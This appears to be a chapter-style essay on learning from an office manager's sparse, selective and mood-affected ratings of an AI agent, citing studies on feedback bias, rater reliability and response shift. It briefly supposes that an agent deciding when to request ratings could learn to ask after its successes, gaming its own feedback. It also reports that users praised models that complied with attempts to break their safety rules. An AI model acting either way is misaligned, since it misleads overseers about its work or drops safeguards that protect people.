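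A similar change appeared in a five-month experiment in 2000. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent of that name that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users moved between rooms and talked. Cobot was mostly in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. It had already become popular by answering questions about who talked to whom. The researchers then let it act unprompted and learn from users' reactions.

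Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could propose a topic or quote a newspaper (four actions), start a word game known as a roll call (two), comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or stay silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as feedback but gave them less weight. It credited feedback mainly to its latest chosen action. Because users' tastes differed, it learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room.

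Between 10 May and 10 October, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. Only 254 users gave any feedback, and they rewarded or punished just 3,171 of the actions, or 5%. Most lost interest quickly, and 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times, almost a fifth of the total, and another keen trainer, User S, gave it 69 times.

For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing, and its policy stayed close to random. It learned much more for the two keen trainers, Users M and S. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for User M chose them with probability 0.99. User S liked remarks about the mood of the room, and the policy for User S chose them with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. When either user was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences.

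Even so, the average reward per action fell over the five months. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), the longer account, also plots the total amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike. That fell too, both overall and for Users M and S, so the decline was not simply a shift from praise to complaint. The researchers' main explanation for the two keen trainers is that they stopped rating Cobot once it behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional slip.

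The explanation is plausible, but the log is not enough to confirm it, because users can stop giving feedback when they are bored as well as when they are content. The researchers had no separate measure of satisfaction, and they note that LambdaMOO users valued novelty and that a popular feature could become an irritant. Cobot's policy matched what User M had rewarded, but this does not show that User M still enjoyed roll calls in the fifth month.

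Either way, average reward was a poor measure of Cobot's success, and the same problem can disrupt learning. Suppose an agent scores silence as zero and chooses the action with the highest average. The manager praises the first ten bookings of the 9:15 train, then takes them for granted and says nothing about the next thirty. The average falls from 1 to 0.25. If the agent had earlier tried the 9:40 twice and been praised for one of those bookings, its average is 0.5, and the agent switches to that train. Loftin and colleagues warn that a method can abandon a correct action because the person has stopped praising it.

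### Correcting for which actions get rated

Selective rating can make a good agent look poor. Suppose 900 of an agent's 1,000 actions succeed, and the manager rates 5% of the successes and 50% of the failures. The manager then gives 45 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, for a raw approval rate of 47%, even though 90% of the actions succeeded. Collecting more ratings in the same way would reduce the uncertainty around that figure without correcting the bias.

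Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by making each rating stand for the unrated actions like it. If the manager rates one success in 20, each rated success counts as 20 actions. If the manager rates one failure in two, each rated failure counts as two. The 45 thumbs up then represent 900 actions and the 50 thumbs down represent 100, which restores the true figure of 90%. Written with pᵢ for the probability that action i gets a rating, and rᵢ equal to 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, the estimate is

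estimated success rate = Σ(rᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

with both sums taken over the rated actions. It works because an action with a rating probability of 0.05 appears among the ratings one time in 20 and counts 20 times when it does. A learning method can apply the same weights to its updates, so that a flood of complaints does not drown out the ordinary work that pleased the manager.

The weights also magnify mistakes. If the manager accidentally taps thumbs up on a failed booking, that tap counts as 20 successes. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same two weaknesses in recommender systems: the results vary widely from sample to sample, and they depend heavily on getting the probabilities right.

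Getting them right is the hard part, because the ratings do not reveal them. The log of 45 thumbs up, 50 thumbs down and 905 silences fits many different agents:

| True success rate | Share of successes the manager rates | Share of failures the manager rates | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.5% | 6.25% | 45 | 50 |
| 50% | 9% | 10% | 45 | 50 |
| 90% | 5% | 50% | 45 | 50 |

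The rated actions give two counts, but three quantities are unknown: the success rate and the two rating probabilities. Any success rate from 4.5% to 95% fits the record. Calculating the share of failures that the manager rates requires the number of unrated failures, which the log does not contain. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) makes the general point that when the chance of a rating depends on the rating itself, the observed ratings cannot determine the true average without further assumptions.

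In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested how much such assumptions help. They started with 20,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored, kept about half, and sorted those into 18 topics. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. The true share of good answers was 62%, but the simulated ratings gave an estimate of 26%. Weighting each topic by how often users rated it raised the estimate only to 38%, because praise and complaints within a topic still received equal weight.

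The best method added rough expectations that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about two and a half times as likely to rate a bad one. It gave an estimate of 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%. Across 50 repetitions with different simulated users, the range always included the true value.

A feedback dashboard shows how many thumbs arrive but not what share of good answers got one, so Morandi and Viswanathan seem too optimistic in thinking a developer can get these expectations from any dashboard. The expectations also happened to suit the simulated users. When the researchers simulated people who rated good and bad answers equally often, the method was off by 12.5 points, while the uncorrected ratings were off by only 2.5. Expectations based on other people could therefore make the estimate worse for a single operator whose rating habits nobody has measured.

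### Asking at random

The software can supply the missing probabilities by choosing some of the actions to be rated. It picks them at random, regardless of how they went, and asks the manager to rate them. Because the software sets the chance of each request, nobody has to estimate it. Asking about one action in 20 would mean two requests a day from the office agent, as many ratings as the manager gives now. If the manager answers all 60 requests in a month and approves of 54 actions, the estimated success rate is 90%, plus or minus about 8 points.

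Random requests can also make the manager's spontaneous ratings usable. In the example with 905 unrated actions, suppose the software asks the manager to rate 50 of them, chosen at random, and the manager approves of 47 and objects to three. Applied to all 905, those proportions give about 851 successes and 54 failures. Adding the 95 spontaneous ratings brings the totals to 896 successes and 104 failures, a success rate of about 90%. By this estimate, the manager spontaneously rated 45 of 896 successes, or 5%, and 50 of 104 failures, or 48%. Both figures are close to the manager's true rating habits, although the second could easily have been far off because the sample contained only three objections.

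The software could ask about high-stakes actions more often than routine ones, such as one in five payments but one in 50 filed messages, as long as it records the chance of a request for each action and weights the answers accordingly. It must still choose at random within each group, because an agent that decides for itself when to ask could learn to ask after its successes.

Random requests also help with inattention, because they show the manager actions that would otherwise have gone unseen. But the manager still has to look at each action before rating it. A quick thumbs up on an archived message that the manager never opened doesn't show whether the agent should have archived it.

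Some requests will go unanswered, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the manager answers 40 out of 50 requests and approves of 38 actions. The share of good work in the sample is 96% if all ten unanswered requests concerned good work, and 76% if all ten concerned bad work. A few ignored requests leave the range narrow enough to be useful, but 40 ignored out of 50 would make it almost as wide as before. Two quick questions a day that the manager answers reliably are therefore more useful than ten the manager mostly dismisses.

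The rating probabilities also need to be re-estimated from time to time, because the manager's willingness to rate can depend on the agent's recent performance.

### When the agent itself stays silent

An agent that offers help unprompted has a further gap in its feedback. If it suggests rebooking a train after a meeting overruns, the manager can accept or dismiss the suggestion. If it says nothing, it never learns whether the manager wanted help. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, calls this selective feedback. It warns that an agent rewarded for visible acceptances will favour moments when people readily accept and may overlook others who would have benefited.

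Because of this gap, a run of bad luck can permanently stop an agent from doing something the operator would welcome. Suppose the manager would accept 60% of rebooking suggestions, and the agent makes one only when it estimates at least a 50% chance of acceptance. Its initial estimate is 50%. The first three suggestions arrive on busy mornings, and the manager dismisses them all. The chance of three dismissals in a row is about 6%. The agent's estimate falls below 50%, so it stops making suggestions and receives no more feedback that could correct the estimate.

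*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, an agent whose design accounts for this risk. Coco watches its user's screen and decides when to offer help. It learns from whether the user accepts or rejects each offer, but the researchers saw that learning from these reactions alone could lead it to step in less and less, and so to receive fewer reactions. Coco therefore also searches its records for moments when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. It treats these as missed opportunities and learns from them too.

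Ten people used Coco for a week during their normal computer work. The researchers tracked a score from 0 to 1 that falls when Coco makes unwanted offers or misses a need, and the average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. They could count a missed need only when the user asked Coco for help directly. They acknowledge that people may want help without asking, so the true scores were probably lower. The score would also have risen if a user gave up on asking, even if Coco had not improved.

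Searching the records finds only needs that leave a trace. If the manager spends an hour on hold with the rail company, there may be no sign of it on the screen. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends that developers of coding agents log the messages an agent withheld as well as those it showed, so that an evaluator can check what the user was not told. It also warns against treating every dismissal as proof that an alert was wrong, since a correct alert can arrive at a bad time.

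Tang and colleagues suggest randomising the offers where this is safe and ethical. Suppose the office agent would normally stay silent at 100 moments in a month. It instead makes its suggestion at ten of them, chosen at random, and the manager accepts six. That suggests the manager would have welcomed help at about 60 of the 100 moments, although with only ten trials the margin of error is about 30 percentage points.

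To judge a new policy from such a record, Tang and colleagues describe a version of inverse-probability weighting that corrects for how the agent chose its actions, whereas the earlier weights corrected for which actions the manager rated. Each result gets the weight

probability that the new policy would take this action / probability that the old policy took it

When evaluating a policy that always makes the suggestion, the method would give each of the ten random offers a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. If the old policy never made the suggestion at such moments, the record has no results to weight, and no calculation can supply them. The simple form of the method also assumes that one offer does not affect the next, which is doubtful for a manager who has already dismissed two suggestions that morning.

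The agent can make suggestions at random moments if the manager can easily ignore them. It shouldn't try actions such as cancelling a ticket or writing to a supplier this way, because a bad trial does damage that the manager can't easily undo. It can instead ask at random moments whether the manager wants such an action, and carry it out only if the manager says yes.

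## Inconsistent ratings and the effect of mood

Choosing at random which actions the office manager rates doesn't make the ratings accurate. The manager may give the same train booking 4 out of 5 on Monday and 3 on Thursday. In the model of a single rating, this difference can come from noise, the error in one rating (eᵢ), or from shared error, such as the effect of a bad mood (m) on all the ratings in a session.

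Averaging ratings reduces the noise but not the effect of a mood they share. If noise typically moves a rating by 0.8 points, it moves the average of n ratings by about 0.8/√n, which is 0.2 points for 16 ratings. But if the manager gives all 16 on a morning when a bad mood lowers every rating by 0.8 points, the average stays about 0.8 points too low. The margin of error calculated from those 16 ratings would be about 0.4 points either way, so the resulting range would probably not include the true value.

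### Rating the same work twice

Test-retest reliability is how consistently a person rates the same work when they unknowingly rate it twice. To measure it, a researcher waits long enough for the rater to forget the old items, mixes them in with new ones, and compares the two ratings of each. This works for a single operator because it requires neither a second rater nor a correct answer.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains the closest published case to an operator judging their own agent. It studies whether AI assistants should use what they remember about a person. Participants chose between two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when the first preference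 had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, and the researchers trained their model only on strong preferences.

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other. The two answers then agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε²

Agreement of 68% corresponds to ε = 0.2, or one wrong answer in five. This is probably too high as an estimate of outright reversals, because participants who changed their answer to "about the same" also counted as disagreeing with themselves. The sample was small, with a margin of error of at least 11 points.

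Three other studies of related material used hidden or repeated items. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers, many probably written with AI help, as annoying or legitimate. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score machine translations from 0 to 100. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale.

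| Study | What people judged | Agreement with their own earlier judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two AI answers they preferred | Same preference in 68% of 75 repeats |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Whether a phrase was annoying | Same label in 76% and 84% of 80 repeats each |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Similarity of two AI answers | Same score in 67% to 79% of 24 repeats |
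| Zouhar and colleagues | Quality of a translation, 0 to 100 | Scores 5.5 to 14.1 points apart on average |

People change their answers often enough to matter, even when they know the task well. They still agree with themselves more than with others. Different translators' scores for the same translation differed by 13.4 to 20.0 points on average.

A person's ratings can be consistent overall even when their complaints are unreliable. One researcher in the phrase study kept 76% of their labels on a second reading but changed four "annoying" labels. At that person's usual rate, only about eight of the 80 phrases would have been labelled "annoying" the first time, so they may have changed roughly half of their complaints. If most of the office agent's work is acceptable, the manager could repeat their ratings nine times in ten and still often change their mind about the rare thumbs down.

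The time between the two ratings determines which errors the test can detect. If the operator gives both ratings on the same afternoon, their mood is the same, so comparing the ratings detects only noise. Comparing ratings from different weeks also detects changes in mood, and over months the operator's standards may change. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of how people mark mistakes in translations, left two months between ratings.

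Comparing two ratings of the same item won't expose a mistake that the rater makes both times, however long the gap between them. For example, an office manager who never opens attachments can approve the same faulty invoice twice. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), annotators agreed with themselves more when a program had already marked suspected errors. Both readings started from similar hints, so the extra agreement doesn't show that the scores were more accurate.

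### How many ratings a comparison needs

Suppose the agent can answer suppliers in two ways, and the manager would approve of 70% of replies written the first way and 60% of those written the second way. The agent has to find out from ratings which is better. Statisticians usually set two requirements for such a test: a 5% chance at most of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The number of ratings needed for each method is then roughly

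n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and 7.85 follows from the two requirements. For 70% and 60%, the result is about 350 ratings of each method, or 700 in all. At two ratings a day, that takes nearly a year, even if the manager rates nothing else.

Inconsistent ratings bring the two approval rates closer together. If the manager accidentally gives the opposite rating one time in ten, the first method's approval rate falls from 70% to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, and the second's falls from 60% to 58%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the number of ratings needed rises by more than half.

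| Ratings flipped | Approval rates in the record | Ratings needed of each method | Time at two ratings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% and 60% | 350 | About 12 months |
| One in ten | 66% and 58% | 570 | About 19 months |
| One in five | 62% and 56% | 1,050 | Almost 3 years |

The last row uses the error rate implied by 68% agreement. By the time the agent had an answer, the suppliers and the manager's wishes could both have changed.

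Large differences take far fewer ratings to detect. If the manager approved of 90% of replies written one way and 60% of those written the other way, about 30 ratings of each would be enough, which would take a month to collect. Two ratings a day can reveal a bad habit fairly quickly, but they are of little use for choosing between two decent ways of writing replies.

In the table, the manager is as likely to reject a good reply by mistake as to approve a bad one, but real errors may be mostly of one kind. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who judged similar prompts inconsistently also rated harm lower, by about 13 points out of 100 on average. A manager who rates in a hurry may similarly miss faults. If they approve 20% of the bad replies by mistake and never reject a good one, the recorded approval rates are 76% and 68%. The gap is eight points, as with one flip in ten, but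 both methods look better than they are, and more ratings given in the same hurry won't correct that.

### How much error a learner can tolerate

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) measured how a trainer's mistakes affect a learning agent. A simulated robot had to wipe a table with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. It earned 1 point for finishing, lost 1 point for a fatal mistake, such as reaching for a second object with its hand full, and lost 0.01 points for any other step. The trainer was a program that had already learned the task. It gave the learner advice on what to do next at about a quarter of the steps, and the researchers varied the share of this advice that was correct. They trained 100 learners in each condition.

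When 80% of the advice was correct, the learners did about as well as learners with no trainer. At 95%, they did almost as well as those with a perfect trainer. More frequent advice made little difference, and it slightly reduced the learners' reward when only 75% of it was correct. Learners that ignored three-quarters of the advice did better with a poor trainer, because they could rely on their own experience.

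These thresholds don't carry over directly to ratings. The trainer's advice replaced the robot's next action, so a single wrong instruction could end the attempt. A rating arrives after the action, and a learning method can collect several before changing anything. If each rating is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine ratings is right 98% of the time. An agent that writes a permanent rule after every complaint is closer to the robot's situation, because each mistaken rating changes what it does next.

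### Noise in real conversations

In real use, a program often has to infer the rating from what the user writes, and its mistakes add to the user's. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this in two large collections of conversations. WildChat contains everyday requests to ChatGPT models, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. They then asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the feedback in the same conversations. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none.

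Praise was also an unreliable sign of good work. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model when it complied.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per condition. In one condition, the models learned only from whether the user had praised an answer or complained about it. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to imitate, with or without seeing the user's complaint. The table shows the results for WildChat on two tests: MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. Higher scores are better.

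| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as plain labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint, written without seeing it | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to the same requests, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

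Using the content of complaints produced the best scores on the short questions, but on the detailed requests it did worse than ignoring the complaints. The LMSYS results were similar, except that Mistral did not improve on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that revision just 34% of the time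 for the large model and 54% for the small one. Tests that rely on automatic judges will underrate feedback if the judges overlook such repairs.

The reply also has a weakness, because it relied on a judge model to decide whether each problem was fixed. On the real conversations, the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested single revisions, whereas Liu and colleagues tested what a model retains after training.

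For a single operator, the more important difference is whose wishes the feedback expresses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, about 48% of the total. They discarded, for example, a user's complaint that a pasta recipe should be vegan when the original request hadn't said so. That complaint is noise for a model that serves everyone, but an agent that serves only that user needs it. The poor WildBench scores therefore show that feedback from many users can be bad training for general use, not that one operator's complaints are bad training for that operator's agent.

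### Mood, fatigue and the order of ratings

The best-known theory of how mood affects judgement is that people use their feelings as information. When asked how good something is, they partly consult their current mood and mistake it for an opinion about the thing. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this in a 1983 paper, *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, by telephoning fewer than a hundred people on sunny and rainy days. People reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then discounted the weather's effect on their mood.

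Later studies with more data did not confirm the weather result. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day of the survey and found no reliable link. In 2017, a team that included Lucas published nine more tests of the effect of mood and generally found smaller effects than the early experiments had. Weather only weakly affects mood, so these results don't rule out that a furious phone call changes the ratings that follow it. But they are a reason not to assume that every passing mood has a large effect.

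The evidence on fatigue is also disputed. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 parole rulings by Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session and returned to about 65% after a food break. In a reply the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that part of the drop could come from scheduling. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly short, unfavourable ones then. Fatigue may still affect rulings,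 but the fall from 65% to nearly zero is not a sound estimate of how much.

Contrast effects, in which one judgement pushes the next in the opposite direction, have better support and are usually small. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one. In ratings of AI output, Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored slightly lower when a much better one was on the same screen, but they judged the effect on their overall results negligible.

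The wording and arrangement of questions can matter more. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people labelled tweets. They marked 40.0% of the tweets as offensive when two questions appeared on one screen, and 33.8% when the same questions were arranged differently. Redesigning the rating screen could shift an operator's ratings by a similar amount, even if the agent's work stayed the same.

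#### Evidence from people who rate AI output

Few studies have measured the mood of people who rate AI systems. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a program that assigns work to annotators according to their mood and fatigue, but the paper simulates both. Most of the other evidence is indirect.

The most suggestive evidence comes from the phrase study, in which one researcher marked 5.6% of phrases from 2026 papers as annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, which is consistent with the researcher's threshold changing between sessions but not during them. The evidence for a rise is borderline (p = 0.07), and the study can't distinguish a mood from a lasting change of standard. The other researcher felt increasingly annoyed as the work went on, but their rate of "annoying" labels did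 not rise overall. People may therefore be poor judges of whether their own ratings have become harsher.

Reports of tiredness are similarly hard to interpret. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people rated stories, and three of them said afterwards that they had been tired. Of those three, one thought tiredness had changed their ratings and two answered "maybe". In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving lower subjectivity scores after reading several very subjective texts in a row. This fits a contrast effect, but it is only one person's impression.

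Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for fatigue in about two months of labelling by three students. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers took as a sign that the students, especially two of them, were labelling without much thought. But with that mix of labels, a random order would produce runs of about 1.6, so the later runs were only slightly longer than chance. Agreement between the students also fell sharply, though mostly in weeks when exams and deadlines spread their work over many days.

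On this evidence, contrast effects are real but small, and a rater's threshold may shift noticeably from one day to the next. The daily swings that Koren found in film ratings are still the strongest reason to take these shifts seriously. Nobody has a good estimate of how much an ordinary bad mood changes the rating of an AI agent.

### How much a session's ratings are worth

Shared error makes ratings from one session worth less than their number suggests. Let r be the correlation between the errors of two ratings from the same session. In the model of a single rating, it equals the share of the total error variance that comes from mood:

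r = variance of m / (variance of m + variance of e)

If mood typically shifts ratings by 0.5 points and noise by 0.76, then r = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.58) = 0.3. The effective number of ratings is the number of independent ratings that would give an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If ratings from the same session have a correlation of r = 0.3, ten of them give as much information as 10 / 3.7 = 2.7 independent ratings. A hundred would give as much as about 3.3, which is close to the limit of 1/r for any number of ratings from that session. After the first few, the manager would learn more about the agent from a rating made the next day than from another in the same session.

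Ratings provide much more information when the manager spreads them out. Sixty ratings given two a day are equivalent to about 46 independent ones, since each pair counts as 1.54. If the manager instead catches up in four sittings of 15, the 60 are equivalent to fewer than 12. The manager's habit of rating two actions a day is therefore a good one, provided that moods on different days are independent, which they would not be during a stressful month.

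Mood can also increase the number of ratings needed to compare two ways of answering suppliers. If the agent uses only one method each day and the manager gives two ratings a day, the comparison needs about 455 ratings of each method, instead of the 350 calculated earlier. If the agent uses both methods every day and the manager rates one reply of each kind, a bad mood lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

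The value of 0.3 is an illustration, since none of these studies measured r for an operator and their agent. Repeated items could provide an estimate. If the manager's two scores for the same email differ more when given on different days than when given in one session, the extra difference is due to whatever changed between the sessions.

### How an agent can learn a mood

An agent that updates after every session gives the latest mood a large say in what it does next. Suppose it keeps an estimated score for each way of working and updates it with

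new estimate = old estimate + α × (session average − old estimate)

where α is the step size. On reflection, the manager would give short replies 4.0 and long replies 3.8, and the agent has learned both figures correctly. It uses short replies. One morning, after a tense phone call, the manager rates several of them, and the average is 3.2. With α = 0.5, the estimate for short replies falls to 3.6, below the 3.8 for long ones, so the agent switches. The manager is calmer the next day and gives the long replies 3.8, exactly as the agent expected. The estimate for short replies stays at 3.6 because the agent no longer writes any. One bad morning has permanently replaced the manager's favourite with their second choice.

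A smaller step makes this less likely. If moods vary independently from session to session, the typical error they leave in an estimate is

typical mood effect × √(α / (2 − α))

With a typical mood effect of 0.5 points, this error is 0.29 points for α = 0.5 and 0.08 for α = 0.05. If the true difference between the two kinds of reply is 0.2 points, the larger error is enough to reverse the choice regularly, while the smaller one seldom is. However, the lower α also slows learning. When the manager really changes their mind, the agent with α = 0.5 closes half the gap after one session, while the agent with α = 0.05 needs about 14.

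Waiting for a larger batch of samples helps only if the batch covers several sessions. If all 16 samples for an OpenClaw-RL update come from one tense morning and r is 0.3, they provide about as much information as three independent samples. Memory has a similar problem, because the agent may save the rule "keep messages under 20 words" after one irritable remark and follow it for months.

Moods that coincide with particular tasks are harder to deal with, because averaging over many sessions doesn't remove their effect. Suppose the agent prepares a budget summary every Monday, when the manager has just come out of a difficult meeting. Every summary then gets a low score, however well the agent prepares it. The agent will conclude that the manager dislikes the summaries and may shorten them or stop sending them. It could distinguish a bad mood from dislike of the summaries only if it sometimes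 sent the summary on another day, or if the manager also rated other work on Mondays.

Mood affects written corrections less than it affects scores. A manager in a bad mood may give a 3 instead of a 4, and mood may also affect whether the manager complains at all, but a correction such as "this train leaves before the meeting ends" is true or false regardless of mood. An agent that learns from both can safely act on a factual correction immediately and wait for ratings from several days before trusting a low score.

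## When the operator's standards change

Suppose the office manager's ratings of the agent's train bookings average 4.2 out of 5 in March and 3.4 in June. The ratings come from many days, so passing moods are unlikely to explain the fall. The bookings may have become worse, but the manager may also have changed. They may want something else, such as the cheapest train instead of the fastest after a budget cut. They may want the same thing but judge it more strictly, perhaps because a colleague's agent always finds a seat with a table. Or the agent's conduct may have changed what they expect or want. For example, an ordinary booking may disappoint them after two months of excellent ones.

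The agent should respond differently in each case. If the manager now wants cheap trains, the agent should change how it books. If the manager has only become stricter, the best available booking is usually the same as before, and an agent that reacts to lower scores by trying something else will probably do worse. The scores may also have fallen because the agent's good work raised the manager's expectations.

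Health researchers have a similar problem, which they call response shift. When patients rate their own health repeatedly, the meaning of their ratings can change. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes a change in the person's internal standard (recalibration) from a change in which parts matter most (reprioritization) or in what the person thinks the question is about (reconceptualization). The last two are closer to a change in what the person wants. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives an example of recalibration in which a person rated their chronic pain 7 out of 10, had a kidney stone, and afterwards rated the chronic pain 5, though it hadn't changed.

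Such changes can be common. *Response shifting*, a review of interviews with patients, describes a study in which cancer patients changed the group they compared themselves with in 152 of 342 pairs of earlier and later answers (44%).

### Why ratings alone cannot show the cause

The considered judgement j in the model of a single rating can be split into two parts:

j(a, t) = v(a, t) − c(t)

Here v is how well action a serves what the operator wants at time t, and c is the level of service they take for granted. A 0.8-point fall in the rating could come from v dropping by 0.8 or c rising by 0.8. Collecting more ratings doesn't help distinguish these cases, because adding the same amount to both v and c leaves every rating unchanged.

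Comparing ratings of different actions helps somewhat in telling a stricter standard from a new preference. A stricter standard lowers all scores alike and keeps their order, while a new preference can put slow, cheap trains above fast, expensive ones. To detect this change in order, the agent needs ratings of both kinds of train from both periods, and an agent that learned in March to book only fast trains has no recent ratings of slow ones.

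Another approach is to have people judge the past by their current standard. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term "response shift" to a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues evaluated a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the course had helped. The researchers suspected that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatic. They proposed a "then-test", in which participants rate their earlier selves again after the course, so that the before and after ratings use the same standard.

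The office manager can use the agent's log for this instead of relying on memory, because it still contains the March bookings. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied the same idea to language models that score an AI product. When the scores fall, either the product or the judging model may have changed. Li had the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of items that people had already labelled. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

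Suppose a manager gave an agent's March bookings 4.2 and gives its newer bookings 3.4. Having the manager re-rate the March bookings can help explain the drop. If the manager now gives them 3.4 as well, the manager's wishes or standards have changed. If the manager still gives them 4.2, the newer bookings are probably worse. Re-rating is less conclusive with a person than with a model, because a person may remember the old score and repeat it. It also doesn't show whether the manager's wishes or standards changed, unless the old bookings vary enough to reveal a new order of preference.

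### Ratings relative to the agent's usual work

An experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues is the best-known evidence that an agent's behavior can change how people rate it. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, it walked straight through the green squares (bad), took a detour around them (middling) or took the shortest permitted route (good). In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table gives the ratings of the dog's first step in that round, and the sign each rating would have if people compared the step only with the dog's usual behaviour.

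| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating | Expected from comparison alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Middling | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

So people who had seen the dog do worse mildly praised the same step, while everyone else disapproved of it. Only the group with the bad dog differed significantly from the others. Comparison with earlier behavior doesn't fully explain the middle row, because a dog that behaves as usual should get neither praise nor blame. The workers may also have judged the dog against the shortest route, which they had been asked to teach, or lost patience with a third detour. They had also learned the dog's level before they started, whereas an operator has to work out what is normal for an agent from the few actions they see. The experiment shows that earlier behavior can turn praise into blame, but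 not that people judge only by improvement.

#### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues interpret such feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

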